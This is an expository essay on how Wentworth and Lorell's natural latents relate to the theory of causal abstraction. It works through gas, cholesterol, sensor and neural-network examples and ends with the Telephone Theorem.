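# Unifying Natural Latents with Causal Abstraction

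## Two questions about high-level variables

A high-level variable, such as temperature, is a quantity that summarises many finer ones. A litre of gas contains about 10²² particles (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*). Nobody can measure them all, but a single thermometer reading is enough to predict much of what the gas will do. Inflation in economics and the activity of a brain region in neuroscience are summaries of the same kind. Two groups of researchers, working largely separately, have tried to define mathematically what makes such a summary good.

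One group starts from what the parts of a system have in common. Take a gas at equilibrium in a closed container and divide it into chunks that are much smaller than the container but still hold a vast number of molecules. Each chunk alone gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and these estimates are nearly the same. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk carry almost no further information about those in a distant chunk, because collisions scramble the details. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use this gas as a standard example of a natural latent, a variable that can be recovered from each part of a system alone and that accounts for the dependence between the parts.

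The other group starts from action. An experimenter can follow the instruction "set the temperature to 360 kelvin" in many ways, and the instruction is enough to predict the result only if the differences between those ways do not matter. Suppose a monatomic ideal gas starts at 300 kelvin and 100 kilopascals. Heating it to 360 kelvin at constant volume raises the pressure to 120 kilopascals, while compressing it with an insulated piston until it reaches 360 kelvin raises the pressure to about 158. A model in which temperature alone determines pressure will therefore give the wrong pressure for at least one of these methods. Rubenstein and colleagues hold that a statement such as "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only when the model of temperature and pressure agrees with the model of the particles about the effects of interventions. This agreement is called causal consistency,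 and it is the central requirement of the theory of causal abstraction.

In the gas example, the two lines of thought happen to lead to the same variables. If an observer does not know the piston's position, distant chunks of gas share their density as well as their temperature, so the summary of what they share must include both. Adding density also repairs the causal model, since temperature and density together determine the pressure of an ideal gas at equilibrium. The two approaches need not agree in general, and explaining why requires some elementary tools from probability, information theory and causal modelling.

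### Probability and information

A random variable is a quantity with a set of possible values and a probability for each. As a running example, suppose a bag holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Somebody draws a coin at random and flips it twice. The drawn coin C and the two flips X and Y are all random variables, where X and Y are 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

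Entropy measures how uncertain a random variable is. It is defined as H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values, and is measured in bits. An event with even odds has 1 bit of entropy, one with odds of 90 to 10 has about 0.47 bits, and a certain event has none. Before anyone knows which coin came out of the bag, each flip has even odds, so its entropy is 1 bit.

If the first flip is heads, the coin is 90% likely to be the one that favours heads, and the chance of heads on the second flip rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The entropy that remains in Y once X is known, H(Y|X), is about 0.68 bits. The reduction in entropy is the mutual information between the two variables, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), here about 0.32 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, and it is symmetrical, so each flip provides the same amount of information about the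 other.

Once the observer learns which coin it is, the first flip provides no further information about the second, so the 0.32 bits came entirely from uncertainty about the coin. This is conditional independence of X and Y given C, defined as P(x, y | c) = P(x | c) P(y | c).

C is a latent variable, which means the observer never sees it and uses it to explain what is visible. C explains the flips well, but it is hard to infer from so few of them. A single flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about C, close to half the initial amount, while a hundred flips leave practically none. A chunk of gas is like the hundred flips because it contains so many molecules that it nearly determines the temperature by itself. This is why it matters that the gas example uses large chunks rather than single molecules.

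A Bayes net is a compact notation for facts of this sort. It starts with a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows leads back to its start. Each point is a variable, and its parents are the variables with arrows into it. The joint probability must equal the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the coins, the graph is X ← C → Y and the product is P(c) P(x | c) P(y | c).

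For Wentworth and Lorell, a graph is an equation about a distribution, and a distribution satisfies the graph whenever it factors in the stated way. In many textbooks the arrows also represent causes, but here they need not. Even three fully independent variables satisfy X ← C → Y. The two-coin distribution also satisfies the chain X → C → Y, although the first flip doesn't determine which coin came out of the bag. Something has to be added before the arrows can support claims about what would happen if someone intervened.

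### Equations and interventions

The addition is the structural causal model, which Rubenstein and colleagues call a structural equation model. Each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and a noise term, and the noise terms have a probability distribution. The noise terms represent everything the modeller leaves out of the model.

Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The equations are B₁ = E₁, B₂ = E₂ and L = OR(B₁, B₂, E₃), where B₁ and B₂ indicate whether each bulb is on and L indicates whether there is light in the room. The noise terms E₁, E₂ and E₃ are independent fair coin flips, and E₃ can be thought of as daylight. The room is light with probability 7/8.

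An intervention sets a variable from outside. To compute the effect of do(B₁ = 0), one replaces the equation B₁ = E₁ with B₁ = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The chance of light falls to 3/4. With do(B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0) it falls to 1/2, the chance of daylight. In the room, these interventions correspond to removing one or both bulbs. A structural causal model therefore contains a distribution for each intervention, while an ordinary statistical model contains only one distribution.

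The model also has a list of allowed interventions. In the example, the list includes removing bulbs but not switching them on, since the people have no access to the switch. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) keeps the list and describes it as the set of interventions that the modeller cares about, for instance those within someone's control. The list matters because it can determine whether a variable has a single definite effect. If heating at constant volume is the only allowed way to change the temperature of a gas, temperature has one definite effect on pressure. If moving the piston is also allowed, temperature has several possible effects on pressure.

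The two flips described earlier are correlated bits that agree 82% of the time. Suppose a second device generates a fair bit X and copies it to Y, making an error in 18% of cases. In both systems, 1,1 and 0,0 have probability 0.41 each, and the two mixed combinations have probability 0.09 each.

| | Two flips of a hidden coin | Noisy copying device |
|---|---|---|
| What determines Y | the coin C and noise | X and noise |
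| Mutual information between X and Y | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Chance of Y = 1 after observing X = 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Chance of Y = 1 after do(X = 1) | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Observing heads on the first flip is evidence about the coin, but turning the coin over by hand to show heads is not, so the second flip still has even odds. In the copying device, forcing X to 1 does affect Y, because the device copies X. No amount of observational data on X and Y can distinguish the two systems without an intervention or some other knowledge of how they work.

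This matters for comparing the two theories because the conditions for a natural latent, like entropy, mutual information and conditional independence, depend only on the joint distribution of the variables. The conditions can therefore be applied to a system whose causal structure is unknown, which is an advantage, but they do not by themselves determine what an intervention would do.

Deciding which real actions count as interventions also takes some care. According to *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), an action on a treatment variable presumably has to change the treatment's distribution in the intended way without changing how the outcome depends on the treatment. Turning over the first coin by hand meets both conditions. Swapping it for a two-headed coin before the first flip and keeping that coin for the second fails the second condition, because the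 swap makes X equal to 1 but also changes how Y is produced. The same paper contains a proof that the seemingly natural way of matching actions to interventions is circular, so the problem is not due only to careless experimenters.

High-level variables add a further difficulty, because we can set a temperature only by acting on molecules, and countless molecular states have the same temperature. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) proposes treating a high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level interventions that realise it, weighted by their proportions. This yields a definite prediction, but one that depends on the weights. If half the experimenters heat the gas and half compress it, the average pressure at 360 kelvin is about 139 kilopascals, although neither method produces that pressure. For many purposes it is better to find a variable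 whose effect does not depend on the mixture of low-level interventions.

### The case for joining the two theories

Paul Rubenstein, Sebastian Weichwald and their co-authors gave the modern theory of causal abstraction its basic definition, which sets out when two causal models at different levels of detail are consistent. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern thought this definition too permissive, since it relates some models that differ in ways they consider essential, and they proposed a series of stricter ones. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and others then applied the theory to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. Networks suit the theory well because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and manipulate every low-level variable exactly, which they cannot do with a brain or an economy.

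The theory doesn't provide a way to find high-level variables. Its consistency requirement rules out bad summaries but doesn't identify good ones. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no criterion for choosing among the transformations of a model that meet their definition. Even leaving a model unchanged meets it, so the full list of particle positions and velocities counts as a consistent description of the gas.

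In practice, most applications test a high-level model that an expert has proposed, as Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) observe in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. An expert can propose one for two-digit addition because people know how to add, but it is much less clear what to propose for a network that has learned to predict how proteins fold. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* raises the same difficulty about an algorithm for detecting agents in a causal model. The algorithm relies on experiments on variables that already divide neatly into decisions, utilities and chance events, and finding such variables is most of the work.

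John Wentworth and David Lorell address this neglected question. Their work builds on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the LessWrong page *Natural Abstraction* summarises in two claims: for most systems, the information relevant far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, and a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same summaries of it. Wentworth and Lorell prove a result about the second claim. If two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each agent's latent variables fully explain the dependence between those parts, then a natural latent in one agent's model is a function of the latents in the other's. Two natural latents over the same parts must also carry the same information. So once the parts are chosen, the conditions for a natural latent leave very little freedom in the choice of summary, whereas causal consistency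 leaves that choice open.

But the theorems about natural latents don't cover interventions. They would identify temperature as what the chunks of gas share, without guaranteeing that setting it has a single effect on anything. The two theories therefore seem complementary. Natural latents could supply candidate variables, so an expert wouldn't have to guess them. Causal abstraction could then reject the candidates that fail under intervention, which observation alone can't test.

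There appears to be no published theorem that joins the two theories, so unifying them is still a research programme. The closest work is by Saulus and colleagues, who learn the high-level variables from low-level measurements instead of asking an expert for them. They assume that many low-level variables share the same causes and effects, as genes or neurons with similar functions might, so that a small number of latent factors can carry all the causal influence between them. Under this assumption, they prove that the factors form a causal abstraction of the low-level system. With further assumptions, they prove that the factors are unique up to simple changes of description. They test the theory in simulations where the right answer is known and apply the method to a neural network that does arithmetic.

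This work within causal abstraction makes progress on where variables come from. However, it identifies these factors by the pattern of shared causes and effects in the low-level graph, rather than by many separate parts of the system carrying the same information. It is still an open question whether such redundancy could also identify them, and under what assumptions.

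## Causal abstraction: consistency under intervention

Rubenstein and colleagues use research on cholesterol and heart disease to motivate their definition of causal consistency. Doctors once regarded total blood cholesterol as an important variable in the risk of heart disease. Researchers assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it, but higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease in some experiments and increased it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL (low-density and high-density lipoprotein), and the current consensus is that LDL raises the risk of heart disease while HDL lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the disease. The experiments may all have been sound, but "raise total cholesterol" does not specify how much to change each kind.

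### Two models and two maps

A causal abstraction relates two structural causal models of the same system. In the cholesterol case, the low-level model has variables for LDL, HDL and heart disease. Using invented numbers, suppose a patient's risk score is R = 20 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.2 × HDL + N, where the noise N varies between patients and averages zero. The high-level model has only total cholesterol, T, and the same risk score, R.

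The abstraction map τ takes each low-level state to a high-level state. Here it adds the two kinds of cholesterol and leaves the risk score unchanged, so τ(LDL, HDL, R) = (LDL + HDL, R). If the low-level state is random, applying τ to it gives a distribution over high-level states.

The intervention map ω takes each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level one. Write P(i) for the distribution of low-level states after intervention i, and Q(j) for the distribution of high-level states after intervention j. Rubenstein and colleagues call the high-level model an exact transformation of the low-level model if

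τ(P(i)) = Q(ω(i)) for every allowed low-level intervention i.

There are two ways to get from a low-level intervention to a high-level prediction. We can carry out the intervention in the detailed model and summarise the result with τ, or translate the intervention with ω and carry it out in the simple model. The equation requires the two routes to commute, meaning that both give the same distribution.

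Suppose a group of patients has an LDL level of 120 and an HDL level of 50, and two diets change these levels.

| | LDL | HDL | Total cholesterol | Average risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the diets | 120 | 50 | 170 | 22 |
| Diet A | 150 | 50 | 200 | 25 |
| Diet B | 120 | 80 | 200 | 16 |

Both diets set the total to 200, so ω has to map both to do(T = 200). The equation then requires the average risk score after do(T = 200) to be both 25 and 16, which is impossible. Mapping one of the diets to an intervention on the risk score would not help, because that intervention would give every patient the same score, and scores still vary after either diet. Total cholesterol is therefore not a consistent causal variable for heart disease, and Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that reasoning about the causes of the disease requires considering LDL and HDL separately.

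Whether an abstraction is consistent depends on which interventions are allowed. Suppose everyone in the population has an HDL level of exactly 50 and the only available diets change LDL. Total cholesterol then works as a high-level variable, since the risk score is always 5 + 0.1 × T + N. It stops working if the allowed diets include one that changes HDL. Rubenstein and colleagues note that all their own examples of exact transformations would also fail if they allowed more low-level interventions.

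A sum or an average can also be consistent because its parts have equal effects. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for linear models with n inputs and m outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and the weights form a matrix with one column per input. If every column adds up to the same number a, each input has the same total effect on the outputs. The sum of the outputs is a times the sum of the inputs, plus noise, so the average output is an/m times the average input, plus noise. The original theorem prints the coefficient as a/m, but Beckers and Halpern give an/m, which follows from the algebra. In the illustration, the column for LDL adds up to 0.1 and the column for HDL to −0.2, so the theorem does not justify adding them together.

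The definition also requires ω to reach every high-level intervention, so that each has a low-level counterpart, and to preserve the order of interventions. One intervention comes before another if the second sets the same variables to the same values, and possibly sets others too. In the room with two light bulbs, removing one bulb comes before removing both.

Without the requirement on order, the equation can hold even when ω matches interventions in ways that make no sense. In one of Rubenstein and colleagues' examples, two low-level variables X₁ and X₂ have exactly opposite noise terms, so they sum to zero when nobody intervenes, and the high-level model keeps only their sum. If ω maps doing nothing at the low level to "set the sum to zero" at the high level, and maps do(X₂ = 0) to doing nothing, all the distributions still agree. But the high-level model then describes an untouched system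 as a manipulated one. In a second example, an experimenter who has set X₂ can then also set X₁, but the corresponding high-level steps set the sum first to 1 and then to 0, so the second step undoes the first.

Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that if model B is an exact transformation of model A, and model C is an exact transformation of B, then C is an exact transformation of A. A modeller can therefore simplify a system in stages without checking the final model against the most detailed one.

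### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern accept that the two routes must agree, but they argue that exact transformation is too permissive. The equation has to hold for only one distribution of the noise, and a convenient distribution can hide a disagreement between the routes. The modeller also chooses ω separately from τ, and a convenient ω can hide a disagreement too.

Their first remedy is the uniform transformation. It requires that for every distribution of the low-level noise there is a distribution of the high-level noise that makes the equation hold. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition without any probabilities. Let low(u, i) be the low-level state that results from noise values u and intervention i, and define high(u′, j) similarly. There must be a map σ from low-level noise values to high-level ones such that

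τ(low(u, i)) = high(σ(u), ω(i)) for every u and every allowed i.

The uniform definition requires the two models to agree case by case, not only in their overall distributions. In the population where everyone has an HDL level of 50, setting LDL to 150 amounts to setting total cholesterol to 200, and the simple model is an exact transformation. In a population with varied HDL levels, setting LDL to 150 leaves total cholesterol varied too, so the same τ and ω fail. The uniform definition excludes this transformation because the agreement depends on the population.

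Beckers and Halpern motivate this step with a more extreme example. They take two unrelated deterministic models, allow no intervention except doing nothing, and fix the noise so that each model has a single possible outcome. If τ maps every state of one model to the outcome of the other, each model is an exact transformation of the other. As written, the example also satisfies the uniform definition, although Beckers and Halpern state that the definition rules it out. Because τ maps every state to the same place, the equation holds whatever the distribution of the low-level noise. The requirement that τ reach every high-level state does rule out the pair, but Beckers and Halpern add it only at the next step.

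That next step, the τ-abstraction, mainly deals with the freedom to choose ω. For example, two models might describe the same binary variables, X₁ and X₂. In the first, X₂ copies X₁, and experimenters may set X₁. In the second, the variables are unrelated, and experimenters may only set both to the same value at once. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω matches "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though they disagree about whether X₁ affects X₂.

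In a τ-abstraction, the modeller no longer chooses ω, because τ determines it. Applying τ to every low-level state in which X = x gives a set of high-level states. If this set contains exactly all the high-level states in which some variables Y have the values y, then do(Y = y) is the only high-level counterpart of do(X = x). Otherwise, do(X = x) has no counterpart.

In the cholesterol illustration, setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 fixes the total at 200 and leaves the risk score free, so the counterpart is do(T = 200). Setting only LDL to 150 restricts T to values of 150 or more, which neither fixes T nor leaves it completely free, so this intervention has no counterpart. In the copying example, τ leaves states unchanged, so ω has to leave interventions unchanged. "Set X₁ to 1" then means the same in both models, and comparing the models under this intervention reveals that they differ on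 X₂.

Requiring τ to reach every high-level state also prevents the high-level model from being more detailed than the low-level one. Without this requirement, as Beckers and Halpern show, someone could add a master switch to the high-level model, have τ map every low-level state to one where the switch is on, and write arbitrary equations for the off state.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids a separate choice of ω in a different way. Its framework takes probabilities and responses to interventions as basic instead of deriving them from structural equations, and a single map transforms both.

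With τ-abstractions, a modeller can still shorten the list of allowed interventions until the condition holds. Strong abstraction prevents this by requiring the low-level list to include every intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and requiring these counterparts to include every possible high-level intervention.

Beckers and Halpern give two examples of reasonable models that fail this test. One describes a moving object by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Fixing only the mass m leaves both energies free to take any value, because the velocity v and height h can vary, so the corresponding intervention in the energy model is to do nothing. But if an object has a speed of 1 and a height of 1, raising its mass from 1 to 2 doubles both energies, whereas doing nothing leaves them unchanged. If the list contains only doing nothing and interventions that set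 mass, velocity and height together, the energy model is a τ-abstraction, and Beckers and Halpern consider it sensible and useful.

The other example is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. The high-level model has one variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be black. Therefore, no low-level intervention corresponds to setting the upper count to 5,000 and leaving the left count free. A model with a single count for both halves together would be a strong abstraction.

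Constructive abstraction also requires each high-level variable to depend on its own cluster of low-level variables, with no overlap between clusters. Some low-level variables may belong to no cluster. The energy model is not constructive because both energies depend on mass. The model with two pixel counts is not constructive either. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that strong abstractions are always constructive, perhaps under minor technical conditions, but they did not prove it.

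They expect constructive abstractions to be the most common in practice, and their example of an election shows why the form is natural. The low-level model has 99 voters, two advertisements that a campaign can run, and a count of the votes. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and all voters in a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with three group totals and the count with the winning side. Fixing the votes of a whole group has an obvious counterpart among the group totals, but forcing one person to vote in favour does not.

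### The abstract invariance condition

Total cholesterol has its own cluster, containing LDL and HDL, but it still fails to be consistent under intervention. Whether a given set of clusters allows a consistent high-level model depends on the abstract invariance condition, which requires low-level interventions that map to the same high-level intervention to have the same high-level effects.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* states the condition formally. Take any two low-level states v₁ and v₂ with τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), and any noise values u. For each cluster C, let f(v₁, u) be the values the structural equations give the variables in C when their parents have the values in v₁, and define f(v₂, u) in the same way. The condition is that τ(f(v₁, u)) = τ(f(v₂, u)), where τ here means the part of the map that applies to C. This condition depends only on the low-level model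 and τ, so a modeller can in principle check it before writing any high-level equations.

The same paper illustrates the condition with insurance. Claims are approved with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and with probability 0.1 under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. If an analyst records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, the approval probability under a cheap plan could be either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which plan it is. This is the same problem as in the cholesterol example, except that the analyst has merged values of one variable instead of adding two variables.

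Grouping plans 1 and 3 together as effective plans is enough for an exact transformation, because both have the same approval rate. The formal condition is stricter, since it has to hold for each setting of the noise. Each plan in this model has its own noise term, so a particular customer might have a claim approved under plan 1 and refused under plan 3. Which standard to use depends on whether the modeller wants to predict rates or individual cases.

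*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example from nutrition. Restaurant dishes contain carbohydrate, fat and protein, which affect a customer's body mass index. A food scientist proposes to replace the three nutrients with calories, computed from the grams of each as 4C + 9F + 4P. This groups the three nutrients into one cluster of variables, and all combinations with the same calorie count into one cluster of values. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat each contain 36 calories, so the proposal is consistent only if swapping one for the other never affects body mass index. If A affects B and B affects C, Xia and Bareinboim also do not allow a cluster that contains A and C but not B, because it would be both a cause and an effect of B.

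The condition is hard to verify outside such examples, because researchers rarely know the true structural equations. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* adds that the condition is likely to fail whenever someone compresses data without considering it, since losing any detail that matters downstream violates it. The paper's projected abstractions tolerate violations by using the random mixtures of low-level interventions mentioned earlier.

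### Forgotten variables and translations

Geiger and colleagues adapt the theory to neural networks. The networks they study are deterministic given their inputs, so they leave out probability and require only that the two routes lead to the same state. They describe a constructive abstraction by an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable a cluster of low-level variables and a function from the cluster's values to the variable's values. All remaining low-level variables go into one further cluster, which has no counterpart in the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern already allowed leftover variables, but their functions had to be defined for every possible value of a cluster. Geiger and colleagues allow functions to be undefined for some values, which suits neural networks because a group of neurons has countless possible activation patterns and many of them never occur for any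 input.

They prove that every alignment is a combination of three operations: forgetting variables, merging variables and merging values. Their example is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its middle layer has three units, y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y₃ = x₁ + x₂, and its output is half their sum. Forgetting y₃ makes the output depend directly on the inputs, as ½(y₁ + y₂ + x₁ + x₂). One can then merge y₁ and y₂ into a single variable, and merge that variable's values so that it records only which input is larger. The resulting model compares the two numbers and outputs the larger one.

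Geiger and colleagues present this rule as a constructive abstraction of the network. It gives the right answer for every pair of inputs an experimenter might set, but the last merge violates the abstract invariance condition if experimenters can also set the middle units directly. With inputs of 2 and 1, the network has y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 and outputs 2. If an experimenter then sets y₁ to 5, the merged variable still records the first input as the larger, so the rule still gives 2, but the network outputs ½(5 + 0 + 2 + 1) = 4.

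Clusters are useful only if the low-level variables are suitable to group. Neurons often are not, because a network can spread one concept over many neurons that also carry information about other concepts. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a bijective translation (a one-to-one change of variables that preserves every detail of the model) before clustering.

Their example is a model that computes whether two binary inputs are both 1. Its middle variables, Y₁ and Y₂, contain the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. For inputs (1, 1) they are about 1.28 and 0.60, and for inputs (1, 0) about 0.94 and −0.34. Clustering alone fails here. Y₁ is above 0.9 exactly when the first input is 1, but merging all such values of Y₁ into "the first input is 1" violates the invariance condition, because when Y₂ is 0.60, the output is 1 if Y₁ is 1.28 and 0 if Y₁ is 0.94. Rotating the pair back by 20 degrees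 gives two new variables that equal the two inputs, and the output is 1 exactly when they add up to 2.

Setting one of these new variables changes both Y₁ and Y₂ by amounts that depend on the inputs. An experimenter lets the model compute Y₁ and Y₂ as usual, rotates them, overwrites one of the rotated values and rotates back. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of operation an interventional. It replaces the old structural equations with new ones that may still depend on the old. They prove that the interventionals obtained from a bijective translation combine in the same way as ordinary interventions. Two different variables can be set in either order with the same result, and setting a variable a second time replaces the first setting.

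Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use translation followed by clustering to define what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. They discuss a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find clusters of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but they found the algorithm after rotating a hidden layer's activation space. Such a result means little if every translation is allowed, so the definition is relative to a class of translations, such as the linear ones, which the modeller has to choose.

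### What the modeller has to supply

Xia and Bareinboim describe the existing definitions as declarative, meaning that the definitions determine whether one given model is an abstraction of another. They show how to construct the high-level model from the low-level model once the clusters are fixed, so only the low-level model and the map τ still have to be provided.

Sometimes an instrument supplies τ, as a thermometer does for a gas. A blood test that reports only total cholesterol also supplies a τ, but it is the wrong one for heart disease. The invariance condition can reveal the mistake only if the low-level model already distinguishes LDL from HDL.

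## Information preserved at a distance in causal networks

A modeller who wants a causal abstraction must first propose the map τ. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions began as a search for such maps. In *Examples of Causal Abstraction* (2019), an early LessWrong post, he considers pairs of causal graphs, one concrete and one abstract, with a natural correspondence between interventions on the two. Many of his examples come from electronics. Engineers sort the voltages in a circuit into high and low, then replace groups of components with logic gates, and networks of gates with arithmetic operations. When a reader pointed out the papers by Rubenstein and colleagues and by Beckers and Halpern, Wentworth replied that he was working on "essentially the same problem" as Beckers and Halpern.

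Wentworth had a different motive. His series *Abstraction 2020* aims at a theory of abstraction for embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is much smaller than its world, so it can only keep summaries of it. Over the next two years, Wentworth's definitions came to rely less on interventions and eventually dropped the graph too. This made them easier to apply but removed their causal content.

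### Abstract models as answers to queries

Wentworth began by judging an abstract model against a set of queries, his term for questions about the concrete model. The ideal abstract model keeps all the information relevant to the queries and discards the rest. For a street map, the queries concern distances and routes, so the map can leave out potholes and building fronts.

Wentworth noticed that this definition is too generous, because any piece of information is a perfect abstract model if the queries are limited to those it can answer. He therefore used the term "natural abstraction" for cases in which a large set of queries all need roughly the same information. One reader objected that usefulness still depends on people's goals, since somebody might care whether the MD5 hash of a DNA sequence (a number that a standard algorithm computes from it) is prime. Wentworth thought this was technically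 true but not very important, because some summaries, such as DNA written as a string of four letters, serve far more goals than others, such as the hash.

For causal graphs, the queries include the effects of interventions, such as how many patients would recover if a doctor gave them a drug. Wentworth usually calls these queries counterfactuals, though strictly a counterfactual query is about something like whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. He said he habitually ignores the difference because it rarely matters for his problems as long as he has a structural model.

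### The medical sensor

His worked example is a sensor that measures a property X of a patient. It takes n readings, M₁ to Mₙ, each with its own independent error. It then averages them, adds a little more error as it starts and stops, and displays the result Y. The concrete graph has arrows from X to every reading and from every reading to Y. The abstract model replaces all the readings with a single variable M, their average, so its graph is X → M → Y.

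This model easily handles interventions on X and Y. An intervention on M corresponds to setting all the readings at once, which an experimenter can do in many ways. The choice does not affect Y, because Y depends on the readings only through their average. In causal abstraction terms, the sensor satisfies the abstract invariance condition, and the average is a consistent high-level variable for these interventions.

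The model fails on a question about evidence because the full set of readings can reveal more about X than their average does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient's temperature is equally likely to be 37 or 38 degrees. A reading is correct with probability 0.7, and each error of one, two or three degrees, up or down, has probability 0.05. The readings 37, 37 and 40 have the same average as 38, 38 and 38, so the average cannot distinguish the two sets. But the first set favours a temperature of 37 by 196 to 1, since a single error of three degrees explains it, while the second favours 38 by 2,744 to 1.

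To repair the model, M has to keep whatever the readings reveal about X. By Bayes' rule,

P(X | M₁, …, Mₙ) is proportional to P(X) × P(M₁ | X) × … × P(Mₙ | X).

P(X) is already part of the model, so M needs only the product of the other factors, as a function of X. The repaired M therefore consists of the average and this function. In the temperature example, the average and the odds of 196 to 1 or 2,744 to 1 would be enough. For many common kinds of noise, called maximum-entropy or exponential-family distributions, the function has a short form that depends on the readings only through a sum Σ f(Mᵢ). If the noise is normal with a known spread, f(Mᵢ) is just Mᵢ, so the average already contains all the information needed and the original model needs no repair.

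Wentworth also restores the individual readings by attaching them to the graph with arrows from M. The abstract model can then be used to draw inferences from a single reading. It still can't be used to predict the effect of changing one, because the new arrows point the wrong way for a sensor whose readings determine the average.

| Query | Average only | Repaired model with readings attached |
|---|---|---|
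| Effect of setting X or Y | yes | yes |
| Effect of setting all the readings | yes | yes |
| What all the readings imply about X | not in general | yes |
| What one reading implies about X | no | yes |
| Effect of setting one reading | no | no |

The repair makes M larger without extending the range of interventions the model can handle, but it helps when the sensor is part of a bigger system. The repaired M contains all the information in the readings about X and Y, which separate the readings from the rest of the system. Every query about other parts of the system therefore still gets the right answer when M replaces the readings, and the modeller only has to check the immediate neighbourhood. The repaired M has to preserve evidence about causes as well as the effects that any causal abstraction must preserve.

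### From neighbours to distant variables

In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), Wentworth loosened this requirement. A summary no longer has to serve a variable's neighbours, only variables far away. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the arithmetic unit matter to components a few microns away. They don't matter to what appears on the screen, except through the numbers they represent. If A is the part of the system to summarise and B is everything far from it, the summary f(A) must satisfy

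P(B | f(A)) = P(B | A).

Planning requires more, because a planner wants to know the effects of actions. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles may decide to reach the highway by noon and work out the details later. This decision makes sense only if every way of reaching the highway by noon has the same effect on the rest of the trip. Wentworth therefore also required that two interventions on A with the same summary have the same effect on B. This is very close to the abstract invariance condition. The driver may also want to compare routes within Los Angeles, which are interventions on variables far from San Francisco. Wentworth therefore required the predictions to hold under such interventions too.

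The combined criterion covers both observation and intervention, so it comes close to what a joint theory would need. However, there may be no summary much smaller than A that satisfies it.

A modeller cannot always find the summary by inspecting the graph. Wentworth considers a processor in which logic circuits compute from the contents of memory and write their results back once per clock cycle. The graph has a path from the state of the logic circuits at the start of one cycle to their state at the start of the next. But if someone changes the logic state just after a cycle begins, the circuits recompute it from memory, and the next cycle starts as it would have without the change. The arrows alone do not show that the influence along this path is practically zero.

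### The Telephone Theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth then proved a general result about which information can travel far through a network. He named it after the children's game in which a message changes as players whisper it down a line. He defined distance using a sequence of nested Markov blankets. Two variables are far apart if many blankets lie between them. Each blanket encloses the one before it, and anything inside a blanket can affect what lies outside only through it. The blankets could be successive layers of air between a hot toaster and a thermometer, or snapshots of all the molecules in a closed box of gas at successive times.

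Write M₀ for the original message and Mₙ for all the variables in the nth blanket. Because each blanket separates its inside from its outside, the variables form a Markov chain, M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, in which each message depends on earlier ones only through the message just before it. The argument has three steps:

1. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) can never rise as n increases, because Mₙ₊₁ has no source of information about M₀ other than Mₙ.
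2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero. If it is finite at the start, it must converge to some limit, and the loss per step must shrink towards zero.
3. The loss between Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁), the information that Mₙ would still add about M₀ to someone who knew Mₙ₊₁. If the loss is exactly zero, the two messages imply the same probabilities for M₀.

Let fₙ(m) be the probability distribution of M₀ given Mₙ = m. When no information about M₀ is lost between two steps, fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1. This shared value is a conserved quantity containing everything that either message reveals about M₀. Wentworth calls the equation a deterministic constraint. Leon Lang wrote out this exact case for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, including the converse, that such a constraint implies no information about M₀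 is lost. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, cover the limit and continuous variables. They prove that fₙ(Mₙ) always converges in probability to some random variable, even if it changes slightly at every step.

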